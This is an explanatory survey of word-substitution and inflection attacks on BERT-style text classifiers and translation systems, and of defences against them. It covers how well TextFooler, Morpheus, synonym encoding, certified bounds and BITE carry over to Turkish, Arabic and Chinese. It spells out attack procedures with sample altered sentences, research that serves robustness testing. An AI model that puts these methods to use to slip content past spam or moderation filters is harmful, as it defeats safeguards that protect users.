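# Defending text classifiers against altered wording in Arabic, Chinese and other languages unlike English

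## What is a word-substitution attack, and which of its parts depend on the language?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. Most classifiers today are built on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. They do well on ordinary input, but a rewording too small to bother a human reader can change the label. For example, a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same classifier label it negative with 100% confidence. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and presents a software library of methods for producing such failures.

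A word-substitution attack finds swaps like this one automatically. It replaces words with near-synonyms until a model changes its answer, while the meaning should stay the same. A spammer could use one to get past a filter, and researchers use them to test how much a classifier's accuracy depends on exact wording. Word swaps are one kind of perturbation, a small change made to a text to test or fool a model. Other kinds include misspellings and paraphrases of whole sentences.

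Researchers built most word-substitution attacks, and most defences against them, for English. Some parts of these attacks and defences would run unchanged on Turkish or Chinese text. Others depend on an English synonym list, an English grammar tagger, or spaces between words.

### The attack as a search problem

Let $F$ be the classifier and $x$ a text that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for an altered text $x'$ such that

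$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x'; \epsilon_i) \text{ holds for every } i.$$

Each $C_i$ is a limit on the alteration, and $\epsilon_i$ sets how strict it is. A limit might require a similarity score above 0.9 between the original and altered texts, require each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, or cap the share of words that change. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) wrote the problem in this form when adapting English attacks to Chinese.

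The attacker needs the correct label to stay the same, but the formula cannot test this directly. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack using a hypothetical oracle $c$ that always gives the right label, and requires that $F(x') \neq c(x') = c(x) = F(x)$. No such oracle exists, so the limits $C_i$ stand in for it. If they approximate the oracle poorly, a "successful" attack may only have changed the meaning of the sentence, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer.

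Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts, and describe 16 published attacks in these terms:

- The goal is the test for success, here a changed label.
- The transformation produces candidate replacements.
- The constraints throw out candidates that alter the text too much.
- The search method decides which words to try, and in what order.

The goal is the same in any language, since it only compares two labels. The search method is almost as independent of language, because it tries replacements and checks the classifier's scores, so it needs only the boundaries between words. It must choose carefully which replacements to try first, because there are far too many combinations to test them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the variants of each film review in IMDB, a standard English test set, when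 an attacker may swap every word for one of a few similar words, and found a median of $10^{31}$ per review.

The transformation and the constraints depend on the language. Among the 16 attacks, some take their synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built English database of word senses. Some use word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Others hide a word and use BERT to predict what could replace it, which requires a BERT trained on the right language. The constraints use part-of-speech taggers and models that score how similar two sentences are in meaning.

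### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is a common baseline in this field. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for the black-box setting, where the attacker can send texts to the classifier and see the labels and confidence scores it returns, but cannot see its internal workings.

The attack begins by ranking the words of the text by importance. It deletes each word $w$ in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label $y$ falls:

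$$I_w = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w}).$$

Here $F_y$ is the classifier's score for label $y$, and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If deleting "perfect" lowers the positive score from 0.99 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.39. If the deletion also changes the label to $\bar{y}$, the attack adds the rise in that label's score, $F_{\bar{y}}(x_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{y}}(x)$. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. For English, this step relies on the stop-word lists in NLTK and spaCy, two programming libraries for language processing, and on the assumption that a word can be deleted cleanly.

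TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 synonyms, which are the nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.7. Ordinary word vectors place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words occur in much the same contexts. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which have been adjusted to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart, but these vectors cover only English.

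The attack then checks grammar by tagging each word's part of speech with spaCy and keeping only the candidates whose part of speech matches that of the original word.

To check meaning last, the attack puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. It discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

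TextFooler works very well on English. On IMDB, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. Its attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that it turned wrong, was 85%. The ranking step matters a great deal. On MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when it changed the same share of words at random.

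The checks help preserve the quality of the text. Without the sentence encoder, the attack gets a little stronger but the text gets worse. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "their computer animated faces are very expressive" ends in "very diction" instead. Even with every check in place, human judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first.

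Some errors remain because the part-of-speech check accepts a verb in place of a verb, or a noun in place of a noun, even when the form is wrong. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and the animated "faces" of the earlier example became "their computer animated face are very affective". Such errors are fairly rare in English because a word has only a few forms. The check would miss many more in a language where a verb has dozens. Many languages have no such check at all, and Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, had to replace or drop these English resources to run TextFooler in 70 languages.

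### What each defence has to be told about the language

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the model, adding the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and training again. Morris and colleagues' version generates an altered copy of every training text and renews the copies from time to time to match the model's current weak points. With an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a sentence word by word, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 2.23% to 29.63% but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 77.30% to 61.85%. Jin and colleagues got a smaller gain with BERT on MR, from 11.5% to 18.7%. The defence needs everything the attack needs, so this kind of adversarial training is not possible in a language without a working attack. Some variants avoid synonyms by changing the word vectors directly, in the direction that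 most increases the model's error, but they have not helped much against real word swaps. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), one such variant raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 8.73%.

Synonym encoding removes the attacker's choices before the text reaches the model. Wang and colleagues go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. Each word without a code takes the code of its nearest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. It then passes that code to its synonyms that still lack one. "Perfect" and "spotless" would ideally get the same code, so swapping them would change nothing. With this encoder, BERT kept 89.3% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS, an attack that draws on WordNet, against 40.7% without it. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than three points. The method needs a vocabulary list, word frequencies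 and counter-fitted vectors. The frequency order matters, because robustness dropped sharply when Wang and colleagues shuffled the list. They also used the same kind of vectors to build the synonym sets for all the methods they compared, so the figures are weaker evidence about an attacker who works from a different list.

Another family of defenses trains the model on the whole region that a word and its synonyms span. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word's vector during training with a random mixture $\sum_j \beta_j \mathbf{x}_j$ of the vectors $\mathbf{x}_j$ of the word and its synonyms, where the weights $\beta_j$ are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the synonyms. Training on mixtures moves the vectors of a synonym set together, whereas ordinary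 adversarial training shifts one synonym at a time and distorts their relative positions. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that the hull is the best region to train on because it is the smallest convex region that contains every allowed replacement. That is true only relative to the list of replacements. Zhou and colleagues build their list from the eight nearest neighbours of each word in English vectors, and if such a list is incomplete, the hull can leave out valid replacements. Wang and Lin object to the whole approach on similar grounds, arguing that a defender should not have to know how the attacker finds synonyms.

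Certified defences prove that no combination of allowed swaps can change the label. Jia and colleagues do this with interval bounds. For each position in the text, they find the smallest box that contains the vectors of all allowed words, then calculate upper and lower bounds for every number inside the network, layer by layer. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, it does so for all $10^{31}$ variants. Training the network to keep these bounds tight gave 75% accuracy on adversarially altered IMDB reviews, compared with 8% for normal training and 35% for training with randomly altered examples. But the bounds widen with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention (2022)* found them too loose to be useful for BERT. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) limit both how fast the output can change and how fast that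 rate can itself change. They certify 90.7% accuracy on a set of Yahoo questions, but their formulas cover only LSTMs and convolutional networks, which are older types of network.

Random smoothing gives guarantees for larger models because it doesn't depend on their internals. It produces many randomly reworded copies of the input, classifies each, and returns the most common label. *SAFER* (2020) made this work for BERT, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. Smoothing can reduce accuracy on unaltered text. The causal-intervention paper reports that SAFER brought some robustness but lowered this accuracy from 96% to 82%. All of these guarantees hold for a fixed synonym set. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified methods assume the defender has the attacker's set, which is often unrealistic. If the attacker uses a replacement outside the defender's set,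 such as an inflected form that nobody listed, the guarantee no longer applies and the defender gets no warning.

A defender can also try to detect altered texts instead of hardening the model. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In one attack on IMDB reviews, the new words were typically about twelve times rarer, even excluding those absent from the training data. Their detector replaces each rare word with its most frequent near-synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops a lot. When one attack turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", the detector restored "smart" and "sweet", which also restored the positive label. The detector's F1 score, which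 balances missed attacks against false alarms, peaked at 91.4% against a simple baseline attack. Against the PWWS attack, it scored 82.3% on IMDB and 74.2% on shorter reviews.

The detector needs word counts, English word vectors and WordNet. It also assumes that rare words are suspicious, which is doubtful in languages where ordinary words have many rare forms. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RTD-Guard* that, even in English, the detector is weaker against attacks that do not rely on rare words. They use a model trained to tell original words from replaced ones, hide the words this model scores as most likely to have been replaced, and check whether the classifier's confidence shifts. Their method does not need word counts, but it does need a model trained this way in the language concerned.

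Spelling correction guards against misspellings, which are a different attack from word substitution. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, place a word recogniser in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters in between, and predicts the intended word from these and the context. A single well-chosen character edit cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the recogniser brought it back to 75%. The recogniser assumes separate words, an alphabet, a fixed vocabulary and, for simulating typing errors, a QWERTY keyboard. It is also generally ineffective against synonym swaps, as Bouri and colleagues note, because a synonym such as "spotless" is spelled correctly.

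A few defences need no linguistic resources. Label smoothing, for instance, reduces overconfidence by training the model towards slightly less than full certainty. Wang and Lin favour such methods because they need no synonym list. In principle, the methods should also work in other languages, but the six datasets in Wang and Lin's benchmark are all English.

### Three kinds of language

Even in English, language models complicate the idea of a word, because they cut text into subword tokens, pieces that occur often in the training text. A common word usually stays whole, while a rare one is split into several pieces, each with its own vector. Changing a letter or an ending can therefore change the whole sequence of pieces. Pruthi and colleagues found that models with word pieces were more vulnerable to misspellings than models with whole words. A whole-word model turns most misspellings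 into the same "unknown word" token, so an attacker has few distinct inputs to try, while a word-piece model receives a different input for every edit. Subword tokens also cause trouble for defences that draw a box or hull around a word's synonyms, because these assume one vector per word and a split word has several.

Turkish is an agglutinative language, which means it builds words by adding a chain of suffixes, each with one function. *Ev* is "house", and *evlerimizden* is "from our houses", made up of *ev*, *-ler* for the plural, *-imiz* for "our" and *-den* for "from". A synonym list typically gives the lemma, or dictionary form, so it may offer *konut*, "dwelling", for *ev*. Replacing *evlerimizden* with *konut* loses the plural, "our" and "from". Adding the original suffixes to *konut* doesn't work either, because Turkish suffixes change their vowels to match the stem. All three suffixes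 change here, and the correct form is *konutlarımızdan*.

Arabic is also heavily inflected, meaning that its words change form to mark number, case, gender, person or tense. Most words combine a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and sometimes extra consonants. The root *k-t-b* gives *kitāb* "book", *kātib* "writer" and *maktaba* "library". The plural of *kitāb* is *kutub*, which has a new pattern and no suffix. Where Arabic does use endings, one ending often marks several things at once. The *-ūna* of *yaktubūna*, "they write", marks plural, masculine and grammatical mood. Arabic is therefore not strictly agglutinative, even though its written words can be as long as Turkish ones.

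Arabic words are long partly because of clitics, short words written attached to a neighbour. The single written word *wa-sa-yaktubūnahā* means "and they will write it". A stop-word list containing "and" and "it" will not match either of them inside it, and deleting the whole word to measure its importance removes most of a sentence. Arabic also normally leaves out its diacritics, the optional marks for short vowels and doubled consonants. The bare letters *ktb* can stand for *kataba* "he wrote", *kutiba* "it was written" or *kutub* "books", so an attack has to identify the intended word before it can look up synonyms. Lent notes that natural typing errors in Arabic tend to involve diacritics, and that deleting or swapping letters at the edges of a word can produce combinations that the script does not allow.

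Chinese has almost no inflection. *Shū* means "book" or "books", and a verb keeps the same form for every person and tense. A replacement word therefore needs no new ending, so the problem with *konut* does not arise. The difficulty is that Chinese is written without spaces between words, and a word may be one character or several. For example, 东西 ("thing") consists of the characters for "east" and "west", and replacing just one of them with a near-synonym produces nonsense. Liu and colleagues therefore use a program called Jieba to split the text into words before the attack ranks them. For synonyms, they replace WordNet with HowNet, a database that describes Chinese words by their smallest units of meaning.

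Many Chinese characters also share a sound or look alike. Most people type Chinese through pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, so picking the wrong character with the right sound is a common mistake, and readers can still tell which character was meant. An attacker can swap similar characters on purpose, a kind of perturbation that has no close counterpart in English and that a synonym list does not cover.

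"Languages unlike English" covers two separate problems. In Turkish and Arabic, the synonym set contains too few of the forms a word can take, so attacks produce ungrammatical sentences and defences leave gaps. In Chinese, even an adequate synonym set can miss an attack, because the attacker can choose replacements that sound or look like the original instead of sharing its meaning. There is no reason to expect a fix for one problem to help with the other.

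## Why do synonym swaps and the defences against them fail when words take many forms?

An English attack can usually replace a word with a synonym and keep the sentence grammatical. Turkish seldom allows this. Replacing the first word of *Evlerimizden çıktık* ("we came out of our houses") with the bare lemma *konut*, a synonym of *ev* ("house"), gives *Konut çıktık*, roughly "dwelling we came out".

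Keeping the old suffixes gives *konutlerimizden*, which breaks vowel harmony, the rule that a suffix adjusts its vowels to the vowel before it. The correct form is *konutlarımızdan*. The attacker can't store one set of suffixes per stem either, because the preceding vowel may belong to another suffix. "Our" is *-ımız* after the *a* of the plural suffix in *konutlarımızdan*, but *-umuz* after the *u* of the stem in *konutumuzdan* ("from our dwelling"). If a classifier fails on *konutlerimizden*, the cause may be the misspelling and not the synonym, so we learn little about synonyms from the result.

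In Arabic, replacing a noun can also mean changing its adjective, because the two must agree in gender. *Bayt kabīr* means "a big house". *Dār* also means "house", but it is feminine while *bayt* is masculine, so the correct replacement is *dār kabīra*. TextFooler, which changes one word at a time, would produce *dār kabīr*, and its part-of-speech check would accept this because *bayt* and *dār* are both nouns. A stricter grammar check would reject *dār kabīr*, but the attack would then never reach *dār kabīra*, because that takes two changes and the check would reject the phrase after the first. This problem doesn't arise in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender and whose adjectives stay the same whatever noun follows.

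### From ten strings to 420

An English noun has two ordinary forms, singular and plural, so five synonymous nouns give about ten strings. A Turkish noun has two numbers, seven possessive states (no owner, or one of six persons) and six cases, which makes

$$2 \times 7 \times 6 = 84$$

combinations, and five synonymous nouns give $5 \times 84 = 420$. The number of different strings is a little lower because some combinations look alike. *Evleri*, for example, can mean "the houses" as an object, "her houses" or "their house". On the other hand, the calculation leaves out many further suffixes. Güler and Tantuğ (2020), in *Comparison of Turkish Word Representations Trained on Different Morphological Forms*, put the forms of a single lemma in Turkish, Finnish or Hungarian at more than a thousand.

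Synonym encoding can fail when words take many forms. Wang and colleagues let each word share its code with at most ten neighbours, all within a fixed distance. That limit is enough for an English set of ten strings, where each string has nine others to match, but in the Turkish set each has 419. Codes can still spread from neighbour to neighbour, but the chain from *evlerimizden* is not guaranteed to reach *konutlarımızdan*. If it doesn't, the two words keep different codes, and swapping them still changes the classifier's input.

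The defender could loosen the settings until all 420 strings share one code, but then the classifier can no longer tell "in my house" from "to their houses". Merging verb forms can also erase negation, which Turkish marks inside the word, as in *beğendim* ("I liked it") and *beğenmedim* ("I didn't like it"). To measure what a classifier loses without inflection, Güler and Tantuğ trained one set of word vectors on ordinary Turkish text and another on the same text reduced to lemmas. With the lemma vectors, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.66 at sorting news into 13 topics and from 0.73 to 0.58 at judging the sentiment of book reviews. Their classifiers were small and read only 20 words per text, so a modern language model might lose less.

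Training over synonym regions has a different difficulty. Zhou and colleagues draw their mixture weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how close each training point lies to a real word. For $m$ words with the same $\alpha$, the expected sum of the squared weights is

$$E\Big[\sum_j \beta_j^2\Big] = \frac{\alpha + 1}{m\alpha + 1},$$

and one divided by this gives a rough count of the words that contribute to the mixture. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about two words out of ten contribute, so the point resembles an actual substitution. With 420 words, about 39 contribute, and the result is a blur that no attacker could type. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the points back towards real words, but then each training step covers only a couple of the 420 and most forms get very little practice.

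Points that blend several words seem to be a problem even with short English synonym lists. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* adds a penalty that pushes each mixture towards a single real word. In one test, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.6% without the penalty and 78.3% with the strongest penalty.

For robustness guarantees, the number of variants matters less than how far apart their word vectors lie. Jia and colleagues enclose each synonym set in a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate, so adding a word can widen the box but never shrink it. In a rough model where the coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution, going from 10 words to 420 makes the box nearly twice as wide in every dimension. The bounds then grow looser in each layer of the network. Jia and colleagues train a layer that rearranges the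 word vectors to make the boxes tighter, but for Turkish it would have to do this for every synonym set at once.

Random smoothing avoids the box, but larger synonym sets could hurt it too. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes SAFER's loss of accuracy to its random replacements, which form a network that connects many unrelated words. Strings with two meanings would add such links. Sarıtaş, Öz and Güngör (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Turkish*, give the example of *yaz*, which means both "summer" and "write". A synonym set that includes every form of every lemma would contain many more of these links.

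### Holding the grammar fixed

A defender doesn't actually need 420 strings at one position. Only a word marked as plural, "our" and "from" can replace *evlerimizden* in the example sentence. With these features fixed, five lemmas give five strings, which is smaller than the full English set. The procedure has three steps:

1. A morphological analyser turns *evlerimizden* into *ev* + plural + "our" + "from".
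2. A synonym list replaces *ev* with *konut*, leaving the features alone.
3. A morphological generator applies vowel harmony and produces *konutlarımızdan*.

Tools of this kind also exist for some smaller languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) describes one for Bashkir, a relative of Turkish, that captures the sound changes in 41 rules. It also cites a system that combines a language model with a rule-based component for Bashkir word forms. Adding the component raised translation quality from 16.14 to 25.71 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, without retraining the translator.

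Every mistake the analyser or generator makes becomes a mistake in the defence. Some come from ambiguity. The Turkish word *evin* means either "of the house" or "your house". With the synonym *yuva* ("nest" or "home"), "of the home" is *yuvanın* and "your home" is *yuvan*, so the generator produces the wrong word if the analyser picks the wrong reading.

The generator itself also makes mistakes. Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, used a trained generator and kept only languages where its accuracy was above 80%. If accuracy were exactly 80% and errors were independent, the chance of getting all four replacements for a word right would be $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Otherwise, a certified defence would cover a set containing at least one wrong string, and the correct string would be left unprotected.

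A word's synonyms can also depend on its inflected form. Avraham and Goldberg (2017), in *The Interplay of Semantics and Morphology in Word Embeddings*, trained word vectors for Hebrew, which is related to Arabic. The vector for the masculine form of "fell" was close to those for "was killed" and "was injured", because soldiers fall and "soldier" is masculine. The feminine form was close to "was annexed" and "was occupied", because the Hebrew words for "land" and "state" are feminine. A synonym list for the lemma mixes these senses, so an attack or defence that uses it would have to separate them by context.

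Keeping the features fixed doesn't fully work for Arabic. Replacing *bayt* with *dār* changes the gender, so the defender has to allow both *kabīr* and *kabīra* in the adjective's position. Methods like interval bounds treat each position separately, so they also have to cover *dār kabīr* and *bayt kabīra*. The guarantee still holds if the proof succeeds, but the proof is harder because it has to cover phrases that no careful attacker would write.

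Jia and colleagues use another filter that needs no analyser. They allow a replacement only if it doesn't lower the sentence's probability under a language model by more than a set amount. With a good Turkish language model, this filter could remove most forms with the wrong case. In Arabic, it might remove *dār* because it doesn't agree with a masculine adjective next to it.

An attacker could also target the analyser. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023), in *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, tested whether grammatical tags help a parser handle misspelled text. A parser is a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which. They used annotated texts in 14 languages, including Basque, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, and misspelled between 0% and 100% of the content words by dropping, adding, swapping or replacing a letter. They compared parsers that saw only the words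 with parsers that also received tags from an automatic tagger.

One of their parsers, which builds the analysis from left to right, attached 75.7% of words correctly on clean text without tags, and 67.0% when every content word had a misspelling. With detailed tags for features such as case and number, it scored 74.8% on clean text and 60.3% on fully misspelled text. The tagger caused the problem, because its accuracy on these features fell from 83.4% to 65.7%. When the researchers supplied tags predicted from the clean text instead, the parser scored 71.7% on the misspelled text, well above the 67.0% it scored without tags. A simpler parser, which labels each word directly, gained from some types of tag even when they were predicted from the misspelled text.

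The experiment used misspellings, not synonym swaps, and its averages cover languages as different as Finnish and English. Still, it suggests a practical attack. A single wrong letter in *evlerimizden* could make the analyser fail, and the synonym defence would then receive the wrong lemma or none.

### Rare forms, crowded neighbourhoods and shifting pieces

Even a defender willing to handle all 420 strings would have trouble finding them. Güler and Tantuğ counted 2,009,255 different word forms and 1,098,219 lemmas in a Turkish corpus of 950 million words. That is fewer than two forms per lemma on average, although a lemma can have over a thousand. Names and typing errors lower the average, but most of the possible forms evidently never occurred. Ordinary word vectors have no entry for a form missing from the corpus, so an attack cannot look up its neighbours.

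Even when a word form occurs in the training text, it may be too rare to get a good vector. *Morph-fitting* (Vulić, Mrkšić and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the German Wikipedia *katalanisch*, "Catalan", appears 2,097 times and its inflected form *katalanischem* nine times. Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, built 40 dictionaries covering the inflected forms of words in 10 languages and used them to test programs that learn translations from word vectors. The programs did considerably worse on rare inflections, even when the lemma was common, and improved when their training included a simple rule about word forms.

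TextFooler assumes that the words whose vectors are closest to a given word's vector are its synonyms, but in a morphologically rich language, many of them are the same word with another ending. Güler and Tantuğ tested word vectors with the puzzle "aunt is to uncle as mother is to what?", where the answer is *baba*, "father". FastText, a method that builds a word's vector from its letter sequences, returned *dayız*, *dayın*, *dayını*, *dayısıydı* and *dayık*, all forms or lookalikes of *dayı*, the word for "uncle" in the question. Across all the puzzles about meaning, fastText put the right word first 1% of the time, compared with 21% for vectors trained on whole words. FastText helps with missing words because it can build a vector for a form it has never seen, but it also places words with similar spellings close together.

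Vulić and colleagues show a similar trade-off in German. Their method, morph-fitting, uses simple hand-written rules to pull the inflected forms of a word together and push apart opposites such as *stabil* and *unstabil*. The researchers wrote the German, Italian and Russian rules without being fluent in those languages, so extending the method to another language takes little work. Before morph-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of *langsam*, "slow", included *rasch* and *schnell*, which both mean "fast". Afterwards, all five were forms of *langsam*. Removing the opposites makes an attack less likely to reverse a word's meaning, but a list of 50 neighbours may then contain very few synonyms. An attacker would have to group the neighbours by lemma before using them, which again requires an analyser.

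Word vectors can also place words close together because they share grammar rather than meaning. In Avraham and Goldberg's Hebrew corpus, the form for "she looked at" occurred only 17 times, and its three nearest neighbours included "she smiled" and "she weeps", which are also feminine singular but mean something else. On a test of meaning for rare words, vectors that used only the lemma (the dictionary form) scored 0.816, against 0.675 for vectors of the written form, but the lemma vectors' neighbours matched the original word's grammar less often. Adding grammatical tags to the written form made the neighbours match the grammar perfectly, but the meaning score fell to 0.528. Separate representations of the lemma and the grammatical features would let an attacker or defender choose synonyms by the lemma alone.

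Subword tokens are another source of instability. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Inflections!*, found that a common tokeniser with 20,000 pieces split *climbs* into *clim* and *bs*, and *tumbled* into *t* and *umbled*. The piece for the stem can therefore disappear when the ending changes. In Turkish the stem itself sometimes changes. *Kitap* is "book" and *kitabım* is "my book", so a tokeniser that stores *kitap* as one piece can't reuse it in *kitabım*.

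How much this contributes to successful attacks is uncertain. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) notes that tokenisers often split Turkish words at points that only weakly match the boundaries between roots and suffixes, but that splitting at the correct boundaries doesn't automatically produce a better language model. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that studies disagree about whether morphology makes a language harder to model because their experiments don't separate morphology from other differences between languages. Both papers are about language modelling in general and don't measure resistance to attack.

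### Changing only the inflection

An attacker can also keep a word's lemma and change only its form. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, built an English attack of this kind called Morpheus. It goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives of a text in order, tries every inflection of each one with the same part of speech, and keeps the one that most increases the model's error. If the model hasn't failed by the end of the text, Morpheus runs again from the last word to the first. In one example, the model answered "2018" to the original question but "no answer" to the altered version, "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?"

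Morpheus reduced a BERT question-answering model's score on answerable questions from 81.2 to 57.5 out of 100. Choosing inflections at random reduced it only to 74.1, so much of the damage came from Morpheus's search for harmful inflections. Morpheus also reduced the BLEU score of an English-to-French translation system from 43.2 to 20.6. Native US English speakers judged a sample of the altered questions, and about 14% of their judgements were that no human could have written the sentence.

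Tan and colleagues also found a defence that needs little extra training. They recorded how often Morpheus used each inflection, made four altered copies of each training text by drawing inflections in the same proportions, and trained a question-answering model for one more pass over the data. Its score under a new Morpheus attack rose from 73.3 to 82.4, while its score on ordinary text fell from 87.7 to 86.0.

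The search is fast because an English word usually has fewer than five inflections. A text with ten nouns needs fewer than 50 tries for them. In Turkish, with 84 forms per noun, it would need about 840. Jayanthi and Pratapa therefore changed the method when they extended Morpheus to translation from 11 languages into English. They generated 50 randomly reinflected versions of each sentence and kept the one that damaged the translation most. The forms came from UniMorph, a collection of inflection dictionaries, and from a generator trained on it. They trained the translation systems on subtitles of TED talks, with these results for six of the languages:

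| Source language | Training sentences | BLEU, original | BLEU, altered | Fall | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 211,000 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 15% | 1.56 |
| Russian | 208,000 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 54% | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 182,000 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 32% | 1.43 |
| German | 168,000 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 8% | 1.82 |
| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 25.8 | 25.7 | 1% | 2.96 |
| Estonian | 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 2% | 4.72 |

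It would be wrong to conclude that Estonian and Ukrainian resist the attack. The Estonian dictionary covers fewer than 1,000 lemmas, compared with about 28,000 for Russian, so the attack could change very little. Jayanthi and Pratapa found that the fall in BLEU followed the number of changes, which in turn depended on the size of the dictionary. The last column corrects for this. It compares the change in the translation $t$ with the change in the source sentence $s$, where a tilde marks the altered version:

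$$\mathrm{NR} = \frac{100 - \mathrm{BLEU}(t, \tilde{t})}{100 - \mathrm{BLEU}(s, \tilde{s})}.$$

A value of 1 means that the translation changed about as much as the source did. By this measure the Russian system was close to ideal, and systems with less training data were generally less stable. Turkish lost almost a third of its BLEU with a median of one change per sentence, whereas Russian had a median of five. Jayanthi and Pratapa conclude that the amount of training data matters but morphological richness doesn't. However, they calculated richness from the same dictionaries and generator, so their evidence that richness makes no difference is weak.

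Some of the attacks counted as successful did not make the system fail. In the Russian sentence for "the coach fully supported the player", the attack swapped the case endings of the two nouns, so that the player supported the coach. The system translated the new sentence correctly, but the result was scored as damage under BLEU. The same swap is possible in Turkish, where *Kedi köpeği gördü* means "the cat saw the dog" and *Kediyi köpek gördü* means "the dog saw the cat". A wrong inflection in English usually leaves the meaning clear because word order shows who did what. In Russian and Turkish, the endings carry much of that information, so an inflection attack needs a check that the meaning has not changed.

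Natural inflection errors did less harm than the attacks. Jayanthi and Pratapa took texts by learners of Russian and German, corrected everything except the inflection errors, and compared the translations with those of the fully corrected texts. The BLEU scores were 85.8 for Russian and 89.6 for German, where 100 would mean identical translations. The translation systems in this test were stronger and had more training data than those attacked, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the attack figures in the table.

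More recent evidence comes from Polish, which is heavily inflected but not agglutinative. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) trains a small model on the task, uses it to find the most important words, and then tests large language models on texts altered at those words. The alterations took little computation and were unexpectedly effective against the large models. The method accepts any type of perturbation, so researchers could use it to test inflections. For attacks on inflection in Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian, Basque or Korean, the nearest evidence appears to be the 2021 translation results. Those cover only Turkish among the five languages, and translation is a different task from classification.

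### Encoding the base form and the inflection separately

If a classifier reads *take*, *took* and *taken* as the same word with different grammatical labels, changing the form should confuse it less. Tan and colleagues developed this idea in *Mind Your Inflections!* as Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE). A tagger labels the grammatical category of each noun, verb and adjective. BITE then finds the base form using a dictionary and some additional rules, and adds a symbol for the inflection, so *took* becomes *take* plus a past-tense symbol. The usual subword tokeniser runs on this output and can still handle unfamiliar base forms.

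On MultiNLI, where the model decides how one sentence relates to another, Morpheus reduced BERT's accuracy from 83.4% to 58.7%. With BITE, accuracy was 83.0% on ordinary text and 76.1% under attack. Adversarial training did better on the kinds of text used in training, at 83.9% under attack, but scored only 75.8% on other kinds. BITE with the same extra pass of training scored 81.0% on both, presumably because it doesn't depend on examples from a particular kind of text.

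Most of the protection comes from the base form. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the inflection symbols with a single dummy symbol, accuracy under attack rose further, from 76.1% to 80.2%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one point. In translation, the same change raised BLEU under attack from 17.8 to 20.9 but lowered it on ordinary text from 29.6 to 28.1. The inflection symbols carry useful grammatical information, but they also let the attacker's changes reach the model. Removing them all could hide the negation in *beğenmedim* from a Turkish sentiment classifier.

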